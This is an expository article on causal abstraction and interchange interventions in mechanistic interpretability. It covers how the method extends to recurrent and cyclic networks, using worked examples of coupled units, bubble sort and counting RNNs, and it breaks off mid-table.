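# Causal abstraction in recurrent and bidirectionally coupled neural networks

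## What causal abstraction and interchange interventions are

Causal abstraction is a method for explaining how a neural network arrives at its answers. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches the quantities in it to parts of the network. To test the match, the researcher takes an internal value from the network's run on one input, puts it into the run on another input, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover understandable algorithms from trained networks.

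Anyone who has such a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute every internal value exactly and overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But the resulting description is a very long list of multiplications and additions, from which people learn almost nothing about why the network treats two inputs differently. An algorithm with two or three named quantities would be much more useful, provided it describes the network's internal computation and doesn't merely produce the same outputs.

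Researchers developed the method for networks in which influence runs one way, from the input through successive layers to the output. In many other networks, components act on each other in loops, so it is not obvious what "the value this part takes on that input" refers to, or how long a swapped value should stay in place.

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab begins with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15. If S had been 9 in the first calculation, the answer would have been 9 + 5 = 14. To test the hypothesis, the experimenter copies the activity of the part of the network that might carry S from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network outputs 14. If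 the output matches the hypothesis's prediction for this and every other pair of inputs, that part plays the role of S.

### Causal models, solutions and alignments

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the algorithm and the network as deterministic causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism for a variable X is a function F_X that computes the value of X from the values of the other variables. F_X usually depends on only a few of these, called the parents of X. The model can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each parent to its child, and it is acyclic if no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. In a neural network, each neuron's activity is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function.

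A solution is an assignment v of values to all the variables at once that agrees with every mechanism:

v_X = F_X(v) for every variable X.

An acyclic model has exactly one solution, because its variables can be computed in order, starting with those that have no parents. A model with loops may have no solution or several. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Feeding the network an input is a hard intervention on the input variables.

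An alignment connects the high-level model H, which is the algorithm, to the low-level model L, which is the network. It assigns each high-level variable X its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and it may leave some neurons out. It also includes a translation from each group's activity into values of X. The researcher specifies this translation for inputs and outputs. For the variables in between, it comes from running both models on the same inputs and matching the group's activity on each input to the value of X on that input. If two inputs produce identical activity in the group but the algorithm gives X different values, no consistent translation exists, and the alignment fails before the researcher performs any interchange interventions.

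The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under a given alignment if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. This must hold for every intervention that has a translation.

### The swap and its score

Checking all this directly is hopeless for a network whose neurons take real-numbered values, since most conceivable settings of a group correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, keeps to settings that the network actually produces. It needs a base input b, a source input s and a target X. First solve the model on the source and read off the target:

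X(s) = the value of X in Solve(M_s),

where M_s is the model M with its inputs set to s. Then run the model on the base with X fixed at that value. Write M(b; X ← X(s)) for the output. An experimenter can also use several sources at once, each supplying the value of a different target.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree. For one high-level variable X aligned with a group of neurons G,

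IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[ τ( L(b; G ← G(s)) ) = H( τ(b); X ← X(τ(s)) ) ].

Here τ translates the network's inputs and outputs into the algorithm's, and 1[…] is 1 when the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the first pair matches and Y2 for whether the second does. It outputs True when Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

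Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand the weights of a small network that carries this out. Each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon and enters as two numbers: (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square, (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon. In the first hidden layer four neurons hold the differences between the members of the first pair, in both directions and with negative values cut to zero. They add up to a distance p, which is zero exactly when the pair is equal. Four more neurons do the same for the second pair and add up to a distance q. The rest of the network computes the score

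|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

with ε a small positive number. The score is above zero only when one pair is equal and the other isn't, and in that case the answer should be False. (The published formula puts the score under the answer True, which would turn every label round. Under False it gives the outcomes in the paper's own worked figure.) The alignment matches Y1 with the first four neurons and Y2 with the other four.

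For example, only the first pair is equal in the base input, and only the second pair is equal in the source input. The intervention replaces the base's value for the second pair's variable with the source's value.

| Run | Input | Algorithm: Y1, Y2 | Algorithm's answer | Network: p, q | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square | True, False | False | 0, 1.617 | False |
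| Source | square, pentagon; triangle, triangle | False, True | False | 1.581, 0 | False |
| Base, with the second pair's value from the source | pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square | True, True | **True** | 0, 0 | **True** |

Both inputs have the answer False, yet the swap produces True. The network can't have copied that answer from either run, so this pair is a better test than one where the source's own answer matches the prediction. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 triples for swapping both variables from separate sources. The paper's companion code confirms that the algorithm and network agree on all of them, so IIA is 1.

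Real networks rarely reach that, and then the choice of pairs matters. In many pairs, base and source agree on the variable in question, so the swap should not change the output, and a part of the network with no influence would pass. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) therefore report results in *PLOT* separately for pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it fixed. They also warn that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. For a task with two equally likely answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5.

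### Why reading is not enough

Researchers can study a network with less effort by reading its activity without changing it. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activity of one layer. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the property, but the network may not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the technique, describes this as a main limitation, because probes may reveal a correlation between activity and property without showing whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. For example, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

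Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, designed a network in which this happens. It takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden neurons. The first holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output is the second neuron's value, since the other two have output weights of zero. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first neuron and k from the third. Someone with only the probe results would conclude that the network adds i and j, stores k, and then combines them.

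The swap exposes the mistake. If we copy the first neuron's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5), the algorithm predicts 14, but the network still outputs 9. Probes can't replace this test, but they can save labour, and the Stanford AI Lab introduction recommends using them to decide which parts of a large network to test first.

### Rotating before swapping

So far, each high-level variable has been matched to its own set of whole neurons. Training doesn't make a network separate its quantities this way, and one neuron often contributes to several. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects the method, using a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, coded as 0 for false and 1 for true. Two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, hold the inputs after a rotation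 by 20 degrees. The network answers true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), an algorithm that stores the two inputs separately predicts that swapping the first one changes the answer to true. The base gives the hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first neuron produces (0.60, 0.94), for a total of −0.26 after subtracting 1.8, so the network answers false, contrary to the prediction. The network does store the inputs separately, but along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate there and rotating the result forward again gives the hidden values (0.60, 1.28), for a total of 0.08 after subtracting 1.8, and the network answers true.

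Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such an angle automatically. Let h(b) and h(s) be the activity of a layer on base and source, and let R be a rotation. The swap is then

h_new = R⁻¹( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s) ),

where P₁ keeps the coordinates that the experimenter wants to swap and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. So: rotate, take some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, rotate back. Chang and colleagues write the same operation as

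h_new = h(b) + W Wᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) ),

where the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the swapped subspace. In this form it is plain that everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation R and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the network's output after a swap and the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher still has to choose which layer to examine and how many coordinates to give each variable.

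Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned from examples to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. In the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment for both equality variables with an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment with blocks of whole neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the one DAS found reached 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation, which tends to inflate them. However, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and fresh test pairs and got an average IIA of 0.997, so the result looks reliable.

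The same experiment also tested a rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. This algorithm also solves the task perfectly, so no test of input and output could rule it out, but its IIA never rose above 0.55. With the same setting, the equality algorithm's IIA fell from 1.00 in the first layer to 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third.

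A perfect score can still be misleading about what a subspace holds. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "this word entails that word", but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network was storing the two words separately and had not yet computed the entailment. The same attempt to split the equality variable failed (0.51), so in that case the network does seem to have computed the relation itself. An overly flexible search is also a risk, since DAS could raise IIA even in an untrained network once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

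### Where the theory assumes there are no loops

In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues "focus on acyclic causal models" and assume in their definitions that an input determines the value of every variable.

The 2025 theory is more permissive. Its definition of a causal model lets a mechanism depend on any variable, including its own, so cyclic models count as causal models. Its most general relation between two models compares entire sets of solutions, so it also covers models with several solutions. An interchange intervention, however, requires the model to have exactly one solution on the source input, because otherwise "the value of X in Solve(M_s)" is not well defined. The base run must also have exactly one solution after the intervention, so that IIA has a single output to compare. Acyclic models always meet both requirements, but cyclic models may not.

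In the journal version, Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for models with input and output variables, "e.g., acyclic models". An earlier preprint, *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), had "i.e." instead of "e.g.", which excludes cyclic models. Under the journal's wording, a cyclic model could qualify if it has inputs, outputs and a single solution wherever the intervention needs one. But the paper introduces the terms "input" and "output" for acyclic models, where an input depends on no other variable and no other variable depends on an output. A variable inside a loop is neither, so a model that consists only of a loop has no place to insert an input or read an answer. In practice, the published method is for acyclic models.

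### Recurrence and unrolling

A recurrent network carries a vector called the hidden state from one step to the next and updates it with the same function each time: h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), where x(t) is the input at step t. If a diagram of the network has a single node for h, that node has an arrow to itself. Unrolling means drawing a separate copy of every variable for every step, so that h(0) points to h(1), h(1) to h(2), and so on. All arrows then run forward, so the diagram has no loop and the definitions above apply again for any fixed number of steps. Here t counts steps in time. In a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times before it answers, t counts passes through the block. Loops can also run between modules, when two parts of a network each take the other's state as input. Unrolling works for all of these loops, but it turns one variable into many,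 so the experimenter has to decide which copies to swap.

An early study by Geiger and colleagues in 2021 included a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. They found no sign in it of the algorithm they were testing. But the network got only 46% of the test examples right, so its failure to follow a correct algorithm is unsurprising and has little to do with its recurrence.

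A more instructive example is a recurrent network that Chang and colleagues trained to add two four-bit binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits per step, starting from the right, and its hidden state has 16 numbers. The algorithm is the one children learn, with a carry passing from each column to the next. Chang and colleagues looked for the carries in the hidden state at each of the four steps separately. DAS reached an average IIA of 0.991 over five seeds, and in the run they illustrate, each of the three internal carries appeared in the state at the step where the network had read the digits that produce it. This required unrolling the algorithm as well as the network, into three carry variables, each tied to a particular column. An algorithm with a single carry variable, updated at every column, would cover numbers of any length, but its graph would itself contain a loop.

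## How loops enter the theory, in two coupled units and bubble sort

A carry that updates itself is a loop through a single variable. Loops between two components cause more trouble, and most of it already appears in a system small enough to solve by hand. The system has two units, x and y, and each adds half of the other's value to an input of its own:

x = u + 0.5y

y = v + 0.5x

The inputs are u and v. Neither unit can come first in the calculation, because each needs the other's value. But two equations in two unknowns can have a solution, and here it is

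x = (4u + 2v)/3 and y = (2u + 4v)/3.

The base input u = 1, v = 0 gives x = 1.33 and y = 0.67. The source input u = 0, v = 3 gives x = 2 and y = 4. An interchange intervention on y copies its source value, 4, into the base run. The effect on x depends on how long y is held at 4.

### Held and single-step interventions

In a held intervention, y stays at 4 permanently, so x = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The constant replaces y's rule, which would have given 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This cuts the loop because x no longer influences y, though y still influences x. Hard interventions on cyclic causal models are always held interventions.

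In a single-step intervention, the experimenter sets y to 4 once and the network then overwrites it. To predict the result, one has to know how the system runs in time. Suppose both units update at the same moment:

x(t+1) = u + 0.5y(t) and y(t+1) = v + 0.5x(t).

Starting from the settled base state with y set to 4, the values are:

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
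| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| Eventually | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The disturbance passes back and forth between the units and halves at each crossing. Reading x after one step gives 3, the same as under the held intervention, but reading it after the network settles gives 1.33, the same as with no intervention.

The choice between holding y and setting it for one step can decide whether an explanation passes. Suppose somebody proposes the solved formulas as the high-level model, with x = (4u + 2v)/3, y = (2u + 4v)/3 and no arrow between x and y. This model gives the right values for every input. It also predicts that changing y does nothing to x, so x should still be 1.33 after the swap. If the experimenter holds y, x is 3 in the network and the model fails. Setting y for one step and waiting lets x return to 1.33, so the model passes, as it would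 for every pair of inputs. I trust the held result more here, because a disturbance that always fades can't distinguish a model in which y affects x from one in which it doesn't.

Held interventions can also miss a loop. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a paper about inferring causal graphs from data, points out that fixing one variable in a two-way loop breaks the return path, so the effect on the other variable is the same as in a one-directional model. In the example, x changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in y, whether or not x influences y. To find the loop, the experimenter must also hold x fixed and observe y.

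### What the copied value contains

In the source run, y's value of 4 includes feedback through x. The input v supplies 3 and x supplies 1. Since u = 0, x's value of 2 comes entirely from y. Each pass around the loop returns a quarter of the previous amount to y, so the total is 3 + 0.75 + 0.19 + … = 4.

In a one-way network, a copied value also carries the influence of earlier variables, but the swap doesn't change those variables. In the loop, x comes both before and after y. The held swap therefore fixes y at a value that reflects x = 2 and then changes x to 3, and y can't adjust.

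The experimenter could let y keep responding to x by copying the source's input, v = 3, instead of its value of y. The base run then settles at x = 3.33 and y = 4.67. This amounts to adding 3 to y's rule. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, 2025) develops a theory for such interventions, which add to or multiply what a variable's rule produces instead of severing the variable from its causes. So x could end at 1.33, 3 or 3.33, depending on how the experimenter gives the base run the source's y. In a one-way network from y to x, holding y at a value and shifting its rule to produce that value would have the same effect on x.

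### A solution that the network never reaches

Now replace both weights of 0.5 with 2:

x = u + 2y and y = v + 2x.

For the base input, these equations have only one solution, x = −0.33 and y = −0.67. But when the network starts at zero and runs on the same input, x grows without limit, taking the values 1, 1, 5, 5, 21, 21 and so on. The solution is negative although the input and both weights are positive, and the network would stay at the solution only if it started exactly there. An interchange intervention based on the solution would copy a value that never occurs in the source run. A held swap hides the problem here too, because x settles after a single step once y is constant.

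Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, keep the two conditions apart. They write a linear system as X = BX + ε, where the matrix B contains the weights and ε contains the inputs or noise. The equations have exactly one solution if

det(I − B) ≠ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The system is dynamically stable, meaning that disturbances die out, if the spectral radius of B is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, and it measures how fast a disturbance can grow in the long run. For two units with weight w in both directions, det(I − B) = 1 − w² and the spectral radius is |w|.

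| Weight w | det(I − B) | Spectral radius | Equations | Running network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | One solution | Settles there |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | None, or infinitely many if u = −v | Does not settle in general |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | One solution | Diverges in general |

The stable and the unstable loop are more closely related than they look. Take the original equations with weight 0.5, solve the first for y and the second for x, and the result is

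y = 2x − 2u and x = 2y − 2v.

These are the same two equations, so they have the same solution for every input. Read as mechanisms, however, they describe a network with weights of 2, which diverges. The swap also has a different result, because holding y at 4 with the base input now gives x = 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 3. A set of equations therefore doesn't determine the effect of an intervention unless we assign each equation to a variable.

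### Two resting states and the order of updating

Even with the equations assigned to variables, something can be missing. Consider a pair of units without inputs:

x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x).

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. These equations have three solutions: both units at +0.957, both at −0.957, and both at zero. The first two are stable, but zero is unstable because a small deviation shared by both units roughly doubles at each step.

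When the system is at rest in the negative state, an intervention can set y to +0.957 for one step. If the units update simultaneously, x then becomes positive because y was positive, and y becomes negative because x was negative. Their signs continue to swap at every step, forever, because x depends only on the value of y one step earlier, which depends only on the value of x two steps earlier. The system therefore consists of two separate chains of values, and the intervention changes the sign of one of them.

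Sequential updating gives a different result. If x updates first, the positive y makes it positive, the positive x then keeps y positive, and both units stay at +0.957. If y updates first, the negative x returns it to −0.957 before x changes, which in effect undoes the intervention. If both units instead move gradually and at equal speed towards the values their rules prescribe, they meet at zero, where the smallest asymmetry determines which way they go next.

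The result also depends on how long the value is held. With simultaneous updating, holding y at +0.957 for one more step lets x become positive while y is still positive, and the system then stays in the positive state. The same two equations and the same copied number can therefore lead to permanent oscillation, the positive state, the negative state or zero. To say what an intervention on a loop does, a researcher has to specify the starting state, the update order, how long the value is held, and when to read the output.

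None of this comes up in an acyclic model, where updating the variables in any order gives the same result, as long as every variable keeps being updated. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reformulates the theory in terms of category theory, using a single map that applies all of a model's mechanisms at once. Lorenz and Tull prove that in an acyclic model, a setting of the variables is the solution exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that the map leaves it unchanged. With loops, fixed points still solve the equations, but applying the map repeatedly may not reach one.

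### When a cyclic model has exactly one solution

The mathematical theory of cyclic causal models mostly leaves out time and deals with whether the equations can be solved. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that a model with exactly one solution may have none, or more than one, after an intervention. An intervention can also give a solution to a model that had none.

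For an example of a model that breaks, take a unit m that accumulates its input and a unit r that drains it:

m = m + u − r and r = 0.5m.

The first rule keeps m's old value, adds the input u and subtracts r. For m to stay the same, r must equal u, and then m must be 2u. Each input therefore has exactly one solution, which is m = 2 and r = 1 when u = 1, and m = 6 and r = 3 when u = 3. Copying r = 3 from the run with u = 3 into the run with u = 1, and holding it there, changes the rule for m to m = m + 1 − 3, which no number satisfies. In the running network, m would fall by 2 at every step. If both runs have u = 1, r stays at 1 and the rule becomes m = m, which every number satisfies. So any swap that changes the value of r leaves the model without a solution.

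Theorists usually rule out such cases by working with *simple* models. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* defines a cyclic model as simple if, for every subset of its variables, the subset's equations have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. A hard intervention holds some variables fixed and leaves the equations for the rest unchanged, so a simple model still has exactly one solution afterward. A linear model is simple exactly when det(I − B) stays nonzero after deleting the rows and columns of any set of variables. The accumulator isn't simple because the equation for m alone doesn't determine m, and the tanh pair isn't simple because its two equations together have three solutions.

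Simple models include all acyclic ones, but Saha describes the theory for the cyclic cases as much less developed. Even with cycles, a simple model has the unique solutions that an interchange intervention needs. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) define abstraction for acyclic models, but remark that nothing in their definitions or results changes for cyclic models whose equations always have a unique solution. Their definitions should therefore extend to simple models with loops. Simplicity doesn't guarantee that a network reaches its solution, though, since the loop with weights of 2 is simple and diverges.

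Bongers and colleagues also examine when variables can be left out of a model. Every alignment leaves out the neurons it assigns to no high-level variable. Under suitable conditions, the omitted part can act as a black box that returns exactly one output for each input from the rest of the model. In the accumulator, r can be left out because m determines it, which leaves m = 0.5m + u, but m can't be left out because a given value of r doesn't determine m.

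### When a settled state can replace the process

Many cyclic models describe processes that have reached equilibrium. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) gives the example of feedback between supply, demand and price, where fast interactions over time look like an instantaneous loop. Beckers and Halpern report that Rubenstein and colleagues treated the step from a process to its equilibrium as an abstraction in 2017. The low-level model has a copy of each variable for every moment, and the high-level model has one equilibrium value for each.

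The equilibrium model counts as an abstraction of the process only if intervening on the process and letting it settle gives the same result as replacing the corresponding equations in the model and solving it. The results agree if the experimenter keeps every intervention in place and, under each allowed intervention, the process settles in a single state wherever it starts. If the update rules are continuous, they leave that state unchanged, so it solves the equilibrium equations with the held variables fixed. It is also the only solution, because a process that started at a second solution would stay there, contradicting the assumption that every starting point leads to the same state.

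The two units with weights of 0.5 meet these conditions. With weights of 2 the process doesn't settle, and the tanh pair has two stable states. For large networks nobody can check the conditions by algebra, so researchers search for fixed points numerically.

The equilibrium model has no time steps, so it cannot represent an intervention on a single step. If the system has only one equilibrium to return to, a brief disturbance has no lasting effect. If it has several, the effect depends on the path the system takes between them, which the equilibrium equations don't describe.

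Rearranging the equilibrium equations can also make the two procedures disagree. At rest, the accumulator satisfies r = u and m = 2r. These equations can be read as a chain in which the input determines r and r determines m, but the network's wiring runs from m to r. Herbert Simon's 1953 causal ordering algorithm, which *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* describes as deriving a causal interpretation from the structure of a system of equations, would produce the chain's order because r = u can be solved on its own. With u = 1 and m held at 6, the chain predicts r = 1, whereas the network gives r = 0.5 × 6 = 3. The chain is wrong because it keeps r = u, which was derived using the rule for m that the intervention replaced. The chain matches the network on every input, so only an intervention exposes the error.

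Much therefore depends on which interventions the abstraction has to cover. In Beckers and Halpern's framework, each causal model comes with a set of allowed interventions, and an equilibrium model could allow only held interventions. But they warn that the definition used by Rubenstein and colleagues gives too much freedom in matching low-level interventions to high-level ones, which can hide real differences between the models. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) suggests a looser standard for cases such as the ideal gas law, which people may take to describe only gases in equilibrium. This standard assigns probabilities to the different ways of carrying out an intervention and requires only that the average error stay below a threshold. An equilibrium description of a network could meet it and still be wrong about rare unsettled states. But a swap may itself create an unsettled state,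 so these states may not be rare in an experiment that uses swaps.

### What unrolling solves

Unrolling removes the need to solve for an equilibrium. If the two units with weights of 0.5 start at zero and receive the source input, the successive values of y are 0, 3, 3, 3.75, 3.75, 3.94 and so on towards 4. Every copy of y has exactly one value in each run. The same holds for the diverging loop and the tanh pair, if the starting state counts as part of the input. Held and single-step interventions become ordinary interventions on an acyclic model. A held intervention fixes all later copies of y, while a single-step intervention fixes only one copy.

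Unrolling also separates a unit's contribution from what the loop feeds back to it. The first 3 comes from v alone, before x has any influence. An experimenter can copy that value to test what y receives from its input, which isn't possible in the settled state because the value is no longer separate from the loop's effect.

The experimenter still has to choose which values to copy in a held intervention and when to read the output. One option is to copy the source's settled value into every step of the base run, and another is to copy the source's value at each step into the same step of the base run. In the stable linear loop, both eventually lead to x = 3, but in a loop with several stable states they could lead to different ones. For a trained network, the program that runs it already fixes the order of updating.

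A larger difficulty also came up with the carries in binary addition. Separate variables for each step limit the explanation to runs of one length, but a single variable that updates itself reintroduces the loop, now in the high-level model.

### Bubble sort in four stages

Geiger and colleagues show how their theory can make that last move, from separate copies to a single variable. Their example is bubble sort, a method for sorting a list. It compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and continues to the end of the list. It repeats such passes until nothing changes. On the list 3, 2, 1 it goes as follows:

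| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first stage is a fully detailed causal model. It has variables for the list after each pass, the outcome of each comparison, and the number that a pass is carrying to the right. In the first pass, for instance, the comparison of 3 with 2 has the outcome True, and the carried number is 3. The model has infinitely many variables so that it covers lists of any length and any number of passes. Variables that a particular list doesn't need take a blank value. All arrows run from earlier to later operations, so the model is acyclic.

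In the second stage, Geiger and colleagues drop the comparisons and the carried numbers. Only the lists remain, and each depends directly on the one before. For a list of three, the new values after a pass are

first = min(a, b), second = min(c, max(a, b)), third = max(a, b, c),

where a, b and c are the old ones. (The recursive formula printed in the paper would turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 1 and lose the 3, so the formulas here follow the paper's description in words.) This model is still acyclic.

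The third stage merges all of each position's values after the input into a single variable, whose value is an infinite sequence. On the list 3, 2, 1, the first position has the history 2, 1, 1, …, the second has 1, 2, 2, … and the third has 3, 3, 3, …. This merging creates loops in the model. After pass 2, the first and second positions each depend on the other's value after pass 1, so once each history is one variable, arrows run both ways between them.

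The fourth stage merges values by replacing each history with the number at which it stops changing, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. The mechanisms now map the unsorted list directly to the sorted one, without representing the passes. This requires every history to become constant eventually. Bubble sort guarantees that for any finite list, but the histories of the oscillating tanh pair have no final value.

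### What bubble sort proves

The example shows that the theory's ordinary operations can turn an acyclic model into a cyclic one, and that its definitions cover infinitely many variables. It also shows that a loop in a diagram can be harmless. The loop in the third stage comes from grouping values that occur at different times. Every entry in a history still depends only on earlier entries, so the input determines everything.

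It is less clear how much still holds at the fourth stage. If an experimenter takes 7, the smallest number in the source list 9, 8, 7, and puts it into the first position of the base run on 3, 2, 1, the fourth-stage model predicts 7, 2, 3, since its other two positions depend only on the input list. If the experimenter holds the first position at 7 after every pass, the rules above give 7, 1, 3, then 7, 3, 7, and finally 7, 7, 7, because each pass copies the held number further along the list. If the experimenter instead copies the source's whole history for that position (8, 7, 7, …), the result is 7, 7, 8.

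So the prediction is wrong in both cases, and two histories that end in the same number have different effects. Merging values discards the information needed to predict the intervention's effect. The fourth stage is a valid abstraction if the only interventions are changes to the input list, but not if they include swaps inside the algorithm, which causal abstraction mainly studies.

Describing sorting as an equilibrium raises a related difficulty. Geiger and colleagues introduce the example as a cyclic model in which any sorted list is a solution. This is true of the equations for a single pass at equilibrium, since a pass leaves every sorted list unchanged. But if the input was 3, 2, 1, then 4, 7, 9 satisfies those equations as well as 1, 2, 3 does. The equations determine the answer only if they also depend on the starting list.

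The example also involves no neural network. Both the low-level and high-level models are versions of an algorithm whose workings were already known, and the paper computes no interchange intervention accuracy for them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained recurrent network is related to a looping algorithm in the same way.

### A weak definition and an acyclic summary

Lorenz and Tull call Geiger and colleagues' definition of a cyclic model "the weakest possible" in the literature, because it accepts essentially any function on the variables and doesn't require a unique solution. For example, a variable with the values 0 and 1 and the rule x = 1 − x counts as a causal model under this definition, although neither value satisfies the rule. Whoever applies the theory therefore has to exclude such models. Lorenz and Tull say there is not yet a simple way to allow loops and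 general interventions while excluding inconsistent models. Their own theory assumes acyclic models, and they suggest extending it by feeding the output of the all-at-once map back into its input.

Another option is to avoid the loops by describing the system more coarsely. Madaleno and colleagues put all variables that influence each other in a loop into one cluster and draw arrows only between clusters. They illustrate this with five variables:

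X1 = ε1, X2 = 1.2X1 − 0.3X4 + ε2, X3 = 2X2 + ε3, X4 = −X3 + ε4, X5 = 3X2 + ε5.

Here X2, X3 and X4 form a loop. The summary is a chain of three groups, with X1 first, the loop second and X5 last. Of the 52 ways to group five variables, only four give a diagram without loops, and this summary is the most detailed of the four. Madaleno and colleagues prove that, for any diagram, a grouping that removes the loops must keep each loop's variables together. Their proof uses only the shape of the diagram, so it also holds for nonlinear networks.

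Their main result concerns linear systems with no hidden common causes and with independent noise sources, at most one of them Gaussian. The direction of the loop in the example can't be determined from observations alone, because reversing the loop and adjusting the weights gives a model that generates the same data. The reversed loop is unstable because a signal grows to 1.67 times its size on each pass, whereas in the original it shrinks to 0.6 times. But both models have the same three-cluster summary, as does every other model in this class that fits the data. An algorithm can therefore recover the summary from observations without identifying the true model.

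Researchers don't need this for a trained network, since they can read the wiring from the weights. The theorem about groupings is more relevant, but it limits how much detail a summary of a recurrent network can keep. In a typical recurrent network, every hidden unit influences every other within a few steps, so the whole hidden state falls into one cluster and the summary is just input, hidden state, output. Unrolling avoids this by splitting each unit into copies for different steps, but researchers then have to choose among the copies.

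## Recurrent networks that learn to count

Unrolling a recurrent network produces a separate copy of its hidden state for each step. One way to avoid choosing among these copies is to require a single alignment that works for all of them. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tried this on networks that had learned to count, in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*.

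Each network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token. It must answer with the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. It learns only by predicting the next token, without labels for the count. Grant and colleagues left the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks could generalise, and analysed networks that had reached more than 99% accuracy. The main version of the task has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. Another version uses the same token for demonstration and response, so the network must raise its count when it reads that token before the trigger and lower it afterwards.

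The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two standard designs with learned gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state the network keeps at each step and how much new content replaces it. This helps the network hold a value over many steps. A GRU carries one vector from step to step, while an LSTM carries two, which Grant and colleagues concatenated and treated as one hidden state.

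### One counter or two

Two simple programs solve the task. The first has a single counter that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response. The second keeps one count of the tokens shown and another of the responses given, and compares them. Both also store the phase, which is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it.

| Token just read | One counter | Two counters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Count = 0 | Shown = 0, Answered = 0 |
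| Demonstration | Count + 1 | Shown + 1 |
| Trigger | Phase = 1 | Phase = 1 |
| Response | Count − 1 | Answered + 1 |
| End the sequence in phase 1 when | Count = 0 | Shown = Answered |

The programs produce the same output for every input, so only interventions can tell them apart. Suppose the base run has read five demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response, so that four responses remain. The source run has read three demonstration tokens, the trigger and two responses. Each variable that could be copied from source to base leads to a different prediction:

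| Variable copied | Value in base | Value in source | Responses still to come in base |
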